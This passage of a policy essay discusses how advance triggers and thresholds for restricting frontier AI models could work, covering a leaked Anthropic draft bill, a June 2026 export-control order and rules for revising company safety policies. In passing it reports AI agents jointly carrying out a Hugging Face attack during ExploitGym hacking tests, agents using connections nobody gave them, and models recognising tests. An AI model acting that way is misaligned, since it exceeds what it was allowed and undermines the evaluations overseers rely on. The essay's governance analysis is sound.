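A legal threshold may also be so high that no model ever reaches it. Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and it later leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubted the government would ever use the bill's power to block a dangerous model, because its standard was so demanding. The bill would also have let companies pay the evaluators who checked their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

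### The June export-control order

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly without an agreed trigger. The Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

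This was far faster than any statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules.

The government had a response and someone to carry it out, but no public indicator or threshold to trigger it. A company could not tell in advance what would bring on such an order, so it had little reason to build safeguards that would prevent one. When officials lifted the restrictions, outsiders could not tell whether the models had become safer or the company had negotiated well. An administration could also use this power to punish a company it disliked. Amodei's proposal would allow the government to block a model only for four named risks, and would add protections against political favouritism.

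One advantage of discretion over a trigger is that an official can respond to a danger nobody foresaw. A statute could keep some of this advantage by letting an agency suspend a model within a day. The agency would have to publish its reasons, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless a court or independent panel extended it.

### Dangers nobody thought to measure

Advance rules address premise 2 much better than premise 3. A trigger can save the time people would spend deciding, but people still have to know what to look for, and the trigger's indicator has to work on systems they may not understand.

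The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty. AI agents did the damage while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill with ExploitGym. A cyber threshold needs this kind of indicator, but ExploitGym scores would not have revealed that hundreds of agents would work together.

Legislators face the same problem with definitions. Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that the definitions in many bills may not cover later models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts the indicators, arguing in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI.

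Developers could partly get round this by setting triggers for surprises as well as for named dangers. A company might agree to pause whenever an agent uses a connection nobody gave it, whatever the reason, or not to release a model until outside testers can reach a verdict on its safety. People could apply such rules without understanding what the system was doing, so they are the best answer to premise 3 that advance rules offer.

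These rules would be expensive to keep. The second might have delayed Astra for months, since developers do not yet have a reliable way to stop models recognising tests. The company would lose sales during the delay, so its managers would have a strong reason to look for an exception.

If a company reconsiders its rule each time the rule applies, it still has to make the decision, and at the moment when it is least able to think calmly. Yet a rule that nobody can change will go out of date, as Amodei's experience with fixed lists suggests. A company should therefore review its rules at set times, just as the town should review its four-metre threshold every summer and not during a flood.

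An AI company could adopt a similar practice by making its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, and weaker ones could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy in February under this system, but the change would not have applied to any model already close to a threshold. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would last for months, even if a rival were advancing quickly.

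A company that writes such a restriction for itself can repeal it. The restriction would bind only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator that can block models, could refuse the change. The state laws that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe rely on disclosure, incident reports and audits, so for now the company that set a threshold still mostly decides whether to loosen it.
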